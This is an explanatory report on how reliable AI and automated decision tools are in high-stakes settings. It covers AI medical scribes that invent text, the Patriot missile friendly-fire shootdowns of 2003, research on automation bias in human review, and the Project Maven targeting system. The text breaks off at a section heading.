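Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under this law with a section on "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024). The rule requires covered organisations to take steps to identify and reduce discrimination when they use AI and other such tools in care, according to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*.

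In October 2025 a federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but the list of affected provisions in the Federal Register (2026) does not include the section on decision tools. In June 2026 HHS said it would continue to enforce the rule's protections against discrimination based on race, age, disability and other grounds.

However, the government has narrowed what it treats as racial discrimination under a related law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Regulators could previously act on disparate impact, where a neutral policy disproportionately harms one group, even unintentionally. The Justice Department abandoned this approach in December 2025, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* (2026). HHS has since issued a final rule to the same effect, described in KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to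 Determine Discrimination* (2026). Private individuals cannot take over this enforcement, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that they could not sue to enforce disparate-impact regulations under Title VI.

The cost score is a clear example of disparate impact because it left out race but still ranked sicker Black patients below healthier white ones. The 2024 duty to look for discrimination in such tools remains in force. But Section 1557's ban on racial discrimination comes from Title VI, so it is uncertain whether HHS would now act against a hospital whose score was unintentionally biased.

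## AI note-taking in clinics: invented text in medical records

An AI scribe drafts the clinician's note from the audio of a consultation. The sepsis alarm and the cost score each gave hospital staff a number to act on, but a scribe's note becomes part of the medical record, and other doctors may rely on it years later. Some of these notes contain things that nobody said. According to *Beyond human ears*, more than 7,000 physicians at one large health system used scribes in over 2.5 million patient encounters within 14 months.

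### From conversation to signed note

A scribe usually uses a speech recognition model to turn the audio into a transcript, then a large language model to condense the transcript into a note with headings such as history, examination and plan. The clinician should correct the draft before signing it.

The speech recognition stage can transcribe a word wrongly, leave it out or add words that nobody spoke. In one test, Cetraben, a skin cream, appeared in the note as cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet, probably because the names sound alike.

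The language model can leave out important information or change its meaning, for instance by recording a planned heart test as already done. It can also invent text. A British GP writing in BJGP Life describes a scribe whose note said the GP had told a patient to "continue their Prozac". Nobody had mentioned the drug in the consultation, and it did not appear in the transcript, so the error must have entered at the second stage.

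### Invented speech and pauses

The best-known early evidence concerns Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested it on nearly 40 hours of research interviews in which people retold fairy tales or described pictures. Some of the 437 speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers cut the recordings into 13,140 segments of about ten seconds each and ran them through Whisper twice in spring 2023. They then looked for transcripts that differed between the two runs and contained more words than the speaker had said.

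Whisper invented phrases or whole sentences in 187 of the audio segments tested, or 1.4 percent. The researchers judged 38 percent of the affected transcripts harmful because they described violence, made up facts about people, or falsely imitated an authority such as a broadcaster. When one speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added that he had killed a number of people. The true rate of invention was probably higher, because the method compared two transcriptions of the same audio and missed any invented text that was identical in both.

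A rate of 1.4 percent per segment can mean a much higher rate per consultation. A ten-minute consultation contains about 60 ten-second segments. If each had an independent 1.4 percent chance of containing invented text, about 57 percent of transcripts (1 − 0.986⁶⁰) would contain some. However, the 1.4 percent rate comes from an early version of Whisper tested on interviews, not consultations. By December 2023, probably because of an update, only 12 of the 187 segments that had produced invented text still did.

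Koenecke and colleagues suspected that Whisper fills pauses and background noise with plausible text. Recordings of speakers with aphasia were 41 percent non-speech, compared with 15 percent for the other speakers. Whisper invented text in 1.7 percent of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2 percent of segments from the others. After the researchers adjusted for age, education and other differences, a modest link between non-speech and invented text remained. Their estimate implies that going from 15 to 41 percent non-speech raises the odds of invented text by about 28 percent.

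The tendency is much clearer in recordings without speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) found that a larger version of Whisper invented text for 87 percent of such recordings. Adjusting the model's internal signals reduced this to 27 percent, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. This weakness matters in a clinic because a consultation can include long pauses while the doctor examines the patient or types.

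Speech recognition systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented nothing comparable on the 187 segments. However, the comparison favoured them because the researchers had chosen only segments on which Whisper had failed.

### A medical product that deleted its recordings

In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that hospitals were using tools built on OpenAI's Whisper model, although OpenAI advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts" (Burke and Schellmann, 2024, *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*). More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using one of these tools, made by the company Nabla, and it had transcribed an estimated 7 million visits. Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*, so the news report and that study are not fully independent.

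Nabla erased the original audio for what its chief technology officer called "data safety reasons". The company said it knew Whisper could invent text and was working on the problem. It added that no model is perfect and that clinicians had to edit and approve each note.

Once the audio was gone, clinicians' memories were the main check on the transcript. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the reporters, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." The report did not identify a patient harmed by a Nabla note. But without the audio, Nabla could not have shown that its error rate for those visits was low.

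### How often notes contain errors

More recent tests cover complete scribes, from audio to finished note. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the Canadian province chose 20 approved suppliers. Each supplier had produced notes from the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals had checked them:

- Nine scribes invented information, such as a statement that the doctor had found no masses.
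- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen missed important details about a patient's mental health in at least one test.

The province approved these suppliers because accuracy counted for only 4 percent of the score, compared with 30 percent for having a presence in Ontario. A supplier could score zero for accuracy and still pass. The suppliers also generated the notes on their own premises and could have rerun the recordings until they got a good result, so the test may have made the scribes look better than they were.

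Ontario's minister responsible for procurement replied that the errors had occurred in testing rather than in use with doctors, according to Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients*. But the test was supposed to predict how the scribes would perform in practice, although two recordings are too few to estimate an error rate. About 5,000 Ontario doctors now use the scribes.

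A larger audit, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes and obtained 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for errors. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each important error, and a third settled disagreements. At least one important error survived this check in 177 notes, or 31.3 percent.

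Some of these errors were dangerous. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two of the scribes described physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone.

The scribes had no access to patient records, though many hospitals would give them access. Excluding the invented identities and dates that a record might have prevented lowers the rate to 24.8 percent. The result also depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. When Fox and colleagues replaced their strict instruction with a lenient one, the share of suspected errors that a model accepted rose from 9.3 to 79 percent.

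Two clinicians checked separate samples of the accepted errors. One upheld 20 of 21, and the other upheld all 12. They also saw 13 suspected errors that the strict standard had rejected, and judged all of them to be real. The strict standard may therefore undercount errors, or clinicians may tend to agree when asked to check a suspected error.

Even a low error rate produces many faulty notes. A clinician who writes 20 notes a day for 200 days a year writes 4,000 notes. Assuming 1 percent contain a serious error, that is 40 notes a year. The measured rates are higher, but they count all errors, not only serious ones. The lowest rate in the table comes from a supplier's study (Bergman and colleagues, 2026), which Fox and colleagues summarise.

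| Share of notes with an error | Basis | Notes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Assumption, serious errors only | 40 |
| 6.2% | Bergman and colleagues, clinicians' judgement | 248 |
| 24.4% | Bergman and colleagues, automated reviewer | 976 |
| 24.8% | Fox and colleagues, without invented identities and dates | 992 |
| 31.3% | Fox and colleagues, all accepted errors | 1,252 |

Many of the errors in the last two rows would count as serious. Fox and colleagues used a written clinical scale and graded 476 of 617 errors as likely to affect treatment or safety. Clinicians who graded samples sometimes gave higher grades and sometimes lower ones.

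Doctors make mistakes in their notes too, so a scribe could have a high error rate and still be an improvement. The evidence on whether scribes write better notes is mixed. In another supplier's study, Palm and colleagues found invented information in 31 percent of the scribe's notes and 20 percent of physicians' notes on the same visits. Reddy and colleagues compared eleven scribes with eighteen human note-takers on five standard cases, and raters preferred the human notes on every measure. But *Ambient AI in Primary Care* reports that 55 percent of 141 British GPs who used scribes rated the notes as better than standard ones, although 32 percent of users in the same survey reported errors often or always.

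### How much time scribes save

Clinicians have good reasons to want these tools. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* describes a randomised trial in which two AI scribes, DAX and Nabla, improved doctors' well-being scores, and DAX also reduced their reported workload. A separate study at several sites found that scribe users spent 13.4 fewer minutes on electronic records per eight hours of scheduled patient time.

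Studies without a comparison group can exaggerate how much time AI scribes save. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes a group of 3,442 physicians in which the time spent on each note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes among scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes among non-users. Scribe users therefore saved only 12 seconds more per note than non-users. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found a larger saving of about 73 seconds per patient, though it did not assign scribes at random.

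Writing notes faster may not shorten the visit. In the simulation study *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, AI scribes cut documentation time by 69 percent, but the whole encounter was not significantly shorter.

### Documented harm is scarce

Patients have found several errors that clinicians missed. Healthwatch England, the country's official patient watchdog, reports in *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) that one patient noticed a wrong diagnosis in a summary. The patient, who worked in healthcare, got it corrected but described the experience as very traumatising. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes another case in which a scribe dropped the word "null" from "null demyelination", leaving a patient believing they had the nerve damage that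 underlies multiple sclerosis.

None of these audits and reports documents a death or physical injury caused by a scribe's error. Fortune (2025) reported that a false diagnosis from an AI tool had entered a British patient's record, but the tool apparently did not listen to consultations. Healthwatch England collected 44 accounts from people who chose to respond, so it could not estimate how often errors occur. It also said it was unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians.

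The lack of documented injuries is only weak evidence of safety. The audits used simulated consultations, and the time-saving studies measured the effect on doctors. An error in a record can also take years to cause harm. A false aspirin allergy matters only when the patient needs aspirin, and a doctor treating a heart attack would have little reason to suspect that an AI scribe had invented it.

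Regulators have not filled this gap. In January 2026 NHS England published a register of 19 suppliers that had certified themselves as meeting its core requirements, according to Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026). Accounts differ on whether scribes count as medical devices. The Auditor General of Ontario reports that NHS England told hospitals in April 2025 to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices, the low-risk category, but Stanciuc reports that the medicines regulator had not classified scribes as medical devices. US regulators do not treat them as medical devices, according to Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk*.

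### Checking a fluent note against the audio

Ordinary transcription errors often look wrong. Koenecke and colleagues give the example of "orchestra violence", which most readers would correct to "orchestra violins". But an invented sentence can be grammatical and medically plausible, so nothing prompts the clinician to look again. An omission is even harder to notice, because the clinician has to remember what is missing, perhaps after seeing several other patients. Automation bias, which experiments on human review have measured, also makes clinicians less likely to check carefully.

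Replaying the whole recording of a ten-minute consultation would expose most errors, but it would take ten minutes, while a scribe might save only 73 seconds. Checking would be practical if each statement in the note linked to the matching few seconds of audio. If a clinician checked five important statements, such as those about drugs, allergies and the diagnosis, at eight seconds each, the checks would take 40 seconds and leave a saving of 33 seconds.

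Such links need to record when each word was spoken. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a retrained version of Whisper that gives accurate times for individual words. The retrained model invented no harmful text on the recordings where Koenecke and colleagues had found that Whisper did, although it repeated itself on ten of them.

The links also have to lead to the audio, because a transcript can contain the same invented text as the note. If the speech recognition model adds a sentence and the language model summarises it faithfully, the note and transcript will agree because they share the same error (a common-cause failure). Checking the transcript would still have exposed the Prozac error, which was introduced after transcription.

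Links from a note to the recording help people check the statements in the note, but to find omissions, software would have to list the important facts in the recording and look for each one in the note. Automated checks of the statements in a note already work fairly well. In one test cited by Fox and colleagues, an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2 percent of statements in hospital summaries.

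The Auditor General of Ontario recommended that AI scribes require clinicians to confirm that they have reviewed each note. Guidelines already told doctors to check the notes, but doctors did not have to document that they had done so. Requiring confirmation would make it clearer who is responsible for a note, but a doctor without a recording of the visit would still have to check the note from memory.

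Keeping recordings creates a privacy risk. At one Ontario hospital in 2024, an unapproved transcription tool recorded a discussion of patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. A hospital could limit the risk by deleting each recording once the clinician has checked the note against it and signed. But the patients who wrote to Healthwatch England found errors that clinicians had missed. To resolve such cases, a hospital would need to keep the audio long enough for patients to read their notes and challenge them.

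## Patriot missile crews in 2003, and the evidence on human review

AI scribes depend on a clinician to catch their errors before signing the note. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system had a similar duty. A computer classified each object in the sky, and the crew had to stop the system from firing at the wrong one. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Like Knight Capital's order router, Patriot is a rule-based system included here for comparison. Official inquiries published findings on what the crews knew and, in one case, how long they had to decide.

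### How Patriot told friend from enemy

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station. The radar tracks an object, and the computer classifies it by its flight path and other characteristics. In 2003 Patriot's job was to intercept short-range ballistic missiles. It could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal, but it had no general role against aircraft.

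Friendly aircraft identified themselves through a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery sends a signal, and equipment on the aircraft replies with a code. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is weak evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with broken equipment doesn't reply either. Patriot's computer treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile.

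Patriot had a semi-automatic mode, in which it fired only if an operator authorised the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fired unless an operator stopped it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, argues that Safeguard's logic was a poor fit for Patriot because Patriot works lower in the atmosphere, where the computer is more likely to misclassify what it tracks.

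The Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. Crews then used it against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. Hawley says the Army came out of the war overconfident in the system, and then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A nearby Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. The system sent the object an identification request and got no reply. The crew fired a missile, which killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

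The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry. It attributes the loss to a combination of faults, several of which had existed before the aircraft took off:

- **Classification rules.** The rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were very broad, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.
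- **The aircraft's IFF.** It had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had tested Mode 4 successfully before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the equipment answered any signal during the mission.
- **Missing codes.** The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded. A power failure on the aircraft might have silenced Mode 1 too, but the board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely.
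- **Isolation.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
- **Training.** The Army taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms.

The aircraft's crew did not know that the IFF equipment had failed, so they could not correct the fault or follow the procedures for flying home without IFF.

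The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer was likely to reclassify the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting is hard to justify to people who believe a missile is heading for them. The crew also had almost no independent evidence. They knew the computer's classification and that the IFF check had failed, but the computer had already used the failed check to reach its classification.

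US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found no negligence. That finding is evidence against the system, because people who followed the system's procedures correctly still shot down a friendly aircraft.

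### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted targets checked again before any shot. They ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby but leave the computers in automatic mode. The computer could then classify a target and prepare to engage it, but no missile would fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. A Patriot battery mistook one of them for a ballistic missile and told the command centre, which also recorded the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery also reported a missile and judged that the battery itself was the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports made all three crews "increasingly confident".

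The two batteries' agreement was probably very weak evidence of a real missile. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars that were close together and followed the same aircraft could interfere with each other and produce false missile tracks, or "ghost tracks". If interference caused both reports, the second battery was repeating the first one's error. This kind of common-cause failure is especially dangerous because the repeated error looks like confirmation.

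Accounts of the order to fire differ. The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. According to Hawley, the officer in charge said, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to the F/A-18. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

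If Hawley is right, the safeguard that commanders added after the Tornado shootdown meant that an instruction to ready the launchers acted as an order to fire. The standby setting let people control the launchers without giving them a separate decision about the target. To provide a second review, the safeguard would have needed separate commands for readying a launcher and firing it.

### Two wrong targets out of eleven

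The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was protecting, eight of them successfully and the ninth probably so. It also engaged two friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of its eleven targets were friendly. *Machine Failing* gives a figure of 25 percent, or three incidents in 12 engagements, but in one of the three, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it.

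Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down one aircraft for every 20,500. But enemy missiles were so rare that they made up only 9 of the 11 targets it engaged, a positive predictive value of 82 percent. The Defense Science Board similarly said that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for this war, which had about 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

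The board also found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It recommended three main changes:

- The military should find and fix the problems with Mode 4, and add other protection such as safe corridors for returning aircraft.
- Air defence systems should share much more of what they see, so that a battery is not left to judge alone.
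- Operators should have more oversight and control of major actions, which would require new software, displays and training.

The British inquiry's published recommendations dealt more with aircraft and airspace, including closer co-ordination of airspace and research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry added that every aircraft should test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should respond to every type of failure. With either measure, the Tornado's crew could have learned of the fault in time to act on it.

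*Machine Failing* argues that more experienced crews would probably have made little difference, because the IFF problems left them little time or information to overrule the computer. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or taught operators about it. The study attributes these failures to a development process in which soldiers tried the system only when it was nearly finished and major changes had become too expensive. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned about over-reliance on the automatic mode. He says one of the Army's investigators later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

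After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without permission, even in self-defence. This made another mistake less likely, but ballistic missiles can arrive before a crew has time to ask, so Hawley thinks the decision took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, but failing to intercept one can be deadly. In 1991 a software timing error stopped Patriot from intercepting a missile that killed 28 US soldiers in Saudi Arabia.

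The Army also began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. The problem extends beyond Patriot. When a US Navy warship more recently shot down one of the Navy's own jets, investigators blamed rushed training and failed equipment (Seck, 2025, *Five minutes of chaos*).

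### When does a reviewer reduce errors?

People often assume that adding a human reviewer can only make a system safer. But a reviewer can also overrule the machine when it is right. Suppose a machine is wrong in a share e of cases. The reviewer corrects a share c of its wrong answers, but spoils a share f of its right ones. The final error rate is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

A reviewer who corrects half of a machine's errors but changes 2 percent of its right answers to wrong ones would reduce a 10 percent error rate to 6.8 percent. If the machine is wrong only 0.1 percent of the time, the same reviewer would raise the error rate to about 2 percent, twenty times what it was. A reviewer can avoid this by overruling a reliable machine less often, but people who rarely overrule a machine are also less likely to notice when it fails.

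Review can still be worthwhile if it prevents the worst errors and adds only minor ones. The formula counts all errors equally, but shooting down a friendly aircraft and failing to stop a missile may do quite different amounts of harm. The formula is nevertheless useful for identifying c and f as the quantities to measure, since neither can be inferred from a claim that people check a system's output.

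### Radiologists with a wrong second opinion

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured both. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust in the system, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

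| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Implied result for the last 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is calculated by applying the two measured rates to 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones. A reader who copied every suggestion would have been correct in 70 percent of those cases. By this estimate, only the very experienced group did better, and only slightly. The other groups corrected few of the wrong suggestions and rejected a larger number of right ones.

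The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so its figures do not show how well the radiologists would have done alone. The AI was also simulated, and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate. Radiologists who used such a poor system every day might learn to distrust it. With a system that was nearly always right, they might become more trusting and find its rare errors harder to catch.

Experience gave more protection in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery), with and without AI. In some scans, the AI marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false mark. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced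 readers stayed at 19. The groups were too small to show that experts are immune, and the mammogram experiment suggests that they are not.

Warning reviewers about an AI system's errors may not help much. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even when researchers had told them the system was unreliable, and experts were affected too. The same review reports that an AI assistant improved pathologists' results overall but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases.

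An AI can also change a reviewer's confidence without changing her answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had revised their readings after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the category, they gave mixed reasons, sometimes that the AI had pointed out something they had missed. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A colleague who later reads a confident report may treat it as a second opinion, although some of the confidence came from the AI.

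### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer's own ability may also decline. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors working without AI found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations before they had begun using AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards.

A comparison of two periods cannot prove that AI caused the decline, because the patients or the workload may also have changed. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* calls the result a possible sign of dependence and notes that nobody yet knows whether doctors had changed where they looked or how closely they paid attention. Hawley describes a similar loss of skill among pilots who rely heavily on automated flight controls.

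If the decline is real, tests done when a system is introduced will overstate the value of human review, because the first reviewers learned to do the task without the machine. Later reviewers may never have learned to do that, and even the first group gets less practice each year.

### Where people and AI do better together

Colonoscopy also provides some of the best evidence for combining doctors with AI. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that randomised trials have consistently found that doctors detect more adenomas and miss fewer with AI than without it, especially very small ones. AI adds only about nine seconds to each examination. However, doctors using it also remove 39 percent more hyperplastic polyps, and removing these may bring costs and anxiety without preventing cancer.

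The benefit to patients is less certain. Gains in ordinary practice have been smaller than in trials. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* points out that most studies count the growths found, and that nobody has confirmed a reduction in deaths. Finding more tiny growths could lead to fewer cancers, or it could mainly lead to more follow-up examinations.

The combination probably works in colonoscopy because the doctor can check the AI's suggestion at once, whereas a Patriot crew could not look at the aircraft. When the software marks a spot on the live image, the doctor looks at the same tissue, moves the camera and decides. Checking a false mark takes a few seconds, and the doctor keeps searching whether or not the AI has marked anything.

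Results from one task therefore do not carry over to another. Five radiology societies warned in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that recent studies cast doubt on whether a person and an AI will catch each other's errors. They also described the opposite of automation bias, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject sound advice because it comes from a machine. Doctors who have seen an AI make mistakes may be especially prone to it. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical can therefore raise both c and f.

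### What a reviewer needs

Human review most obviously requires time. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, which was too short to call a distant headquarters by relayed radio, and journalists have reported even shorter reviews of targets in Gaza. But more time helps only if the reviewer is paying attention when it matters. After the shootdowns, the general in charge of Patriot training asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that nobody can reliably do this, so designers should not depend on it.

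Independent information matters more than a second reviewer. A second battery with the same kind of radar increased confidence in the F/A-18 error, while a track from a surveillance aircraft or a working link to headquarters could have exposed it. Reviewers at Minab faced a related problem, because the record they relied on was out of date. In a hospital, a radiologist can record her own reading before she sees the AI's, which preserves one judgement that the AI has not influenced. The trainees' changes in confidence show, however, that the AI can still influence her as soon as she sees its output.

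**The power to refuse** has to exist in practice as well as in the rules. Patriot crews were allowed to hold fire, but their training and concern for their own safety pushed them towards shooting. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the officer had done what the Army trained him to do. A reviewer who must explain every refusal but never an approval will soon find it easier to approve.

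Reviewers learn from feedback when to trust the machine, but Patriot crews could not get enough of it from experience. About 60 batteries operated for 30 days, or 1,800 battery-days, and shot at two friendly aircraft. At that rate, a single battery would make such a mistake about once in two and a half years of continuous combat. Crews could learn to recognise these mistakes only through exercises that included false tracks, silent friendly aircraft and wrong classifications. Endoscopists see many more cases, but they too need to hear which growths the AI missed and which warnings were false.

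These conditions can conflict. Giving a Patriot crew another five minutes would improve its judgement, but a ballistic missile might land first. Hawley accepts that a large missile attack requires a high degree of automation, because people who supervised each shot too closely would be overwhelmed. In such a case, the better remedy is to make the machine's classification more reliable through narrower rules, working IFF and safe routes for friendly aircraft.

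### A human in the loop, or someone accountable?

Rules that require human involvement are easy to satisfy without meeting any of these conditions. For about 20 years, US air defence systems had to operate under "positive human control", but Hawley says nobody clearly defined the phrase. Officials and developers could claim to comply as long as somebody sat at the console.

In May 2026, executives from the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, also questioned the "human in the loop" as a way to govern AI. They suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

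The experiments on automation bias give good reasons to agree. Someone who approves hundreds of outputs a day sees each case separately and usually can't change the software. A senior manager responsible for the whole system can measure its error rate, limit its use, or pay for an independent source of data. Fixing the failures in the Tornado case required decisions at that level, because no operator at the console could have narrowed the classification rules or repaired the aircraft's IFF.

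Accountability can also fall on the wrong person. In 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. Investigators criticised the design of the destroyer's touch-screen steering. *Machine Failing* reports that the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, but those responsible for developing the software faced no such consequences. A bank that made its loan reviewers answerable for every AI error would repeat that mistake.

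Accountability also does not catch errors by itself, so a firm that keeps human review still has to test whether it works. It can mix cases with known errors into the reviewers' normal work and count how many they correct. If they correct 90 of 200, their true rate is probably between about 38 and 52 percent. The firm also needs to count how many correct outputs they spoil, because reviewers who reject almost everything would do very well on the first test.

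## Project Maven and Lavender: how accurate were the targeting tools?

Project Maven in the United States and Lavender in Israel are newer military systems that suggest far more targets than Patriot, whose crews had about a minute to judge one object in the sky. Maven began by finding objects such as vehicles in drone video. According to Israeli intelligence officers, Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. An analyst can often confirm that a suggested target is a tank by looking at the picture, but can't tell from a picture whether a man belongs to an armed group.

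### From drone video to strike plans

The Pentagon approved Project Maven in April 2017, when its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. By the end of that year, the team had sent its models to US special forces in Somalia, who found the software useless and disconnected it. This account comes from *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of *Project Maven*, the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson's history of the programme. With help from a contractor, the operators later found some uses for the models. During one raid, a model detected a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human observers had seen, but more than half of its detections were wrong.

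Early on, models labelled clouds as flying school buses and, in Afghanistan, mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book.

Google, an early partner, left after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir went on to build the Maven Smart System, which puts many kinds of intelligence on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Computer vision models mark possible targets with yellow boxes. The user picks a target, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result, all on one screen. According to *Maven, a System That Analyzes Satellite Data to Identify Targets*, the map also outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue.

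In late 2024, Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, was added to Maven. Commanders can use it to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Language models speed up the steps after objects are found in the images, but they do not find the objects themselves. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. The Pentagon has since ordered its suppliers to remove Claude, following a dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Test results for the system with Claude may therefore not apply to the version that replaces it.

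The system now depends on several models in sequence, and an error in one can pass to the next, a criticism Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute makes in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. If detecting an object, identifying it, ranking it and choosing a weapon were each done correctly 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, all four would be correct in only about 66 percent of cases (0.9⁴). A published accuracy figure for object detection covers only the first of these steps.

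### What the 60 percent figure measures

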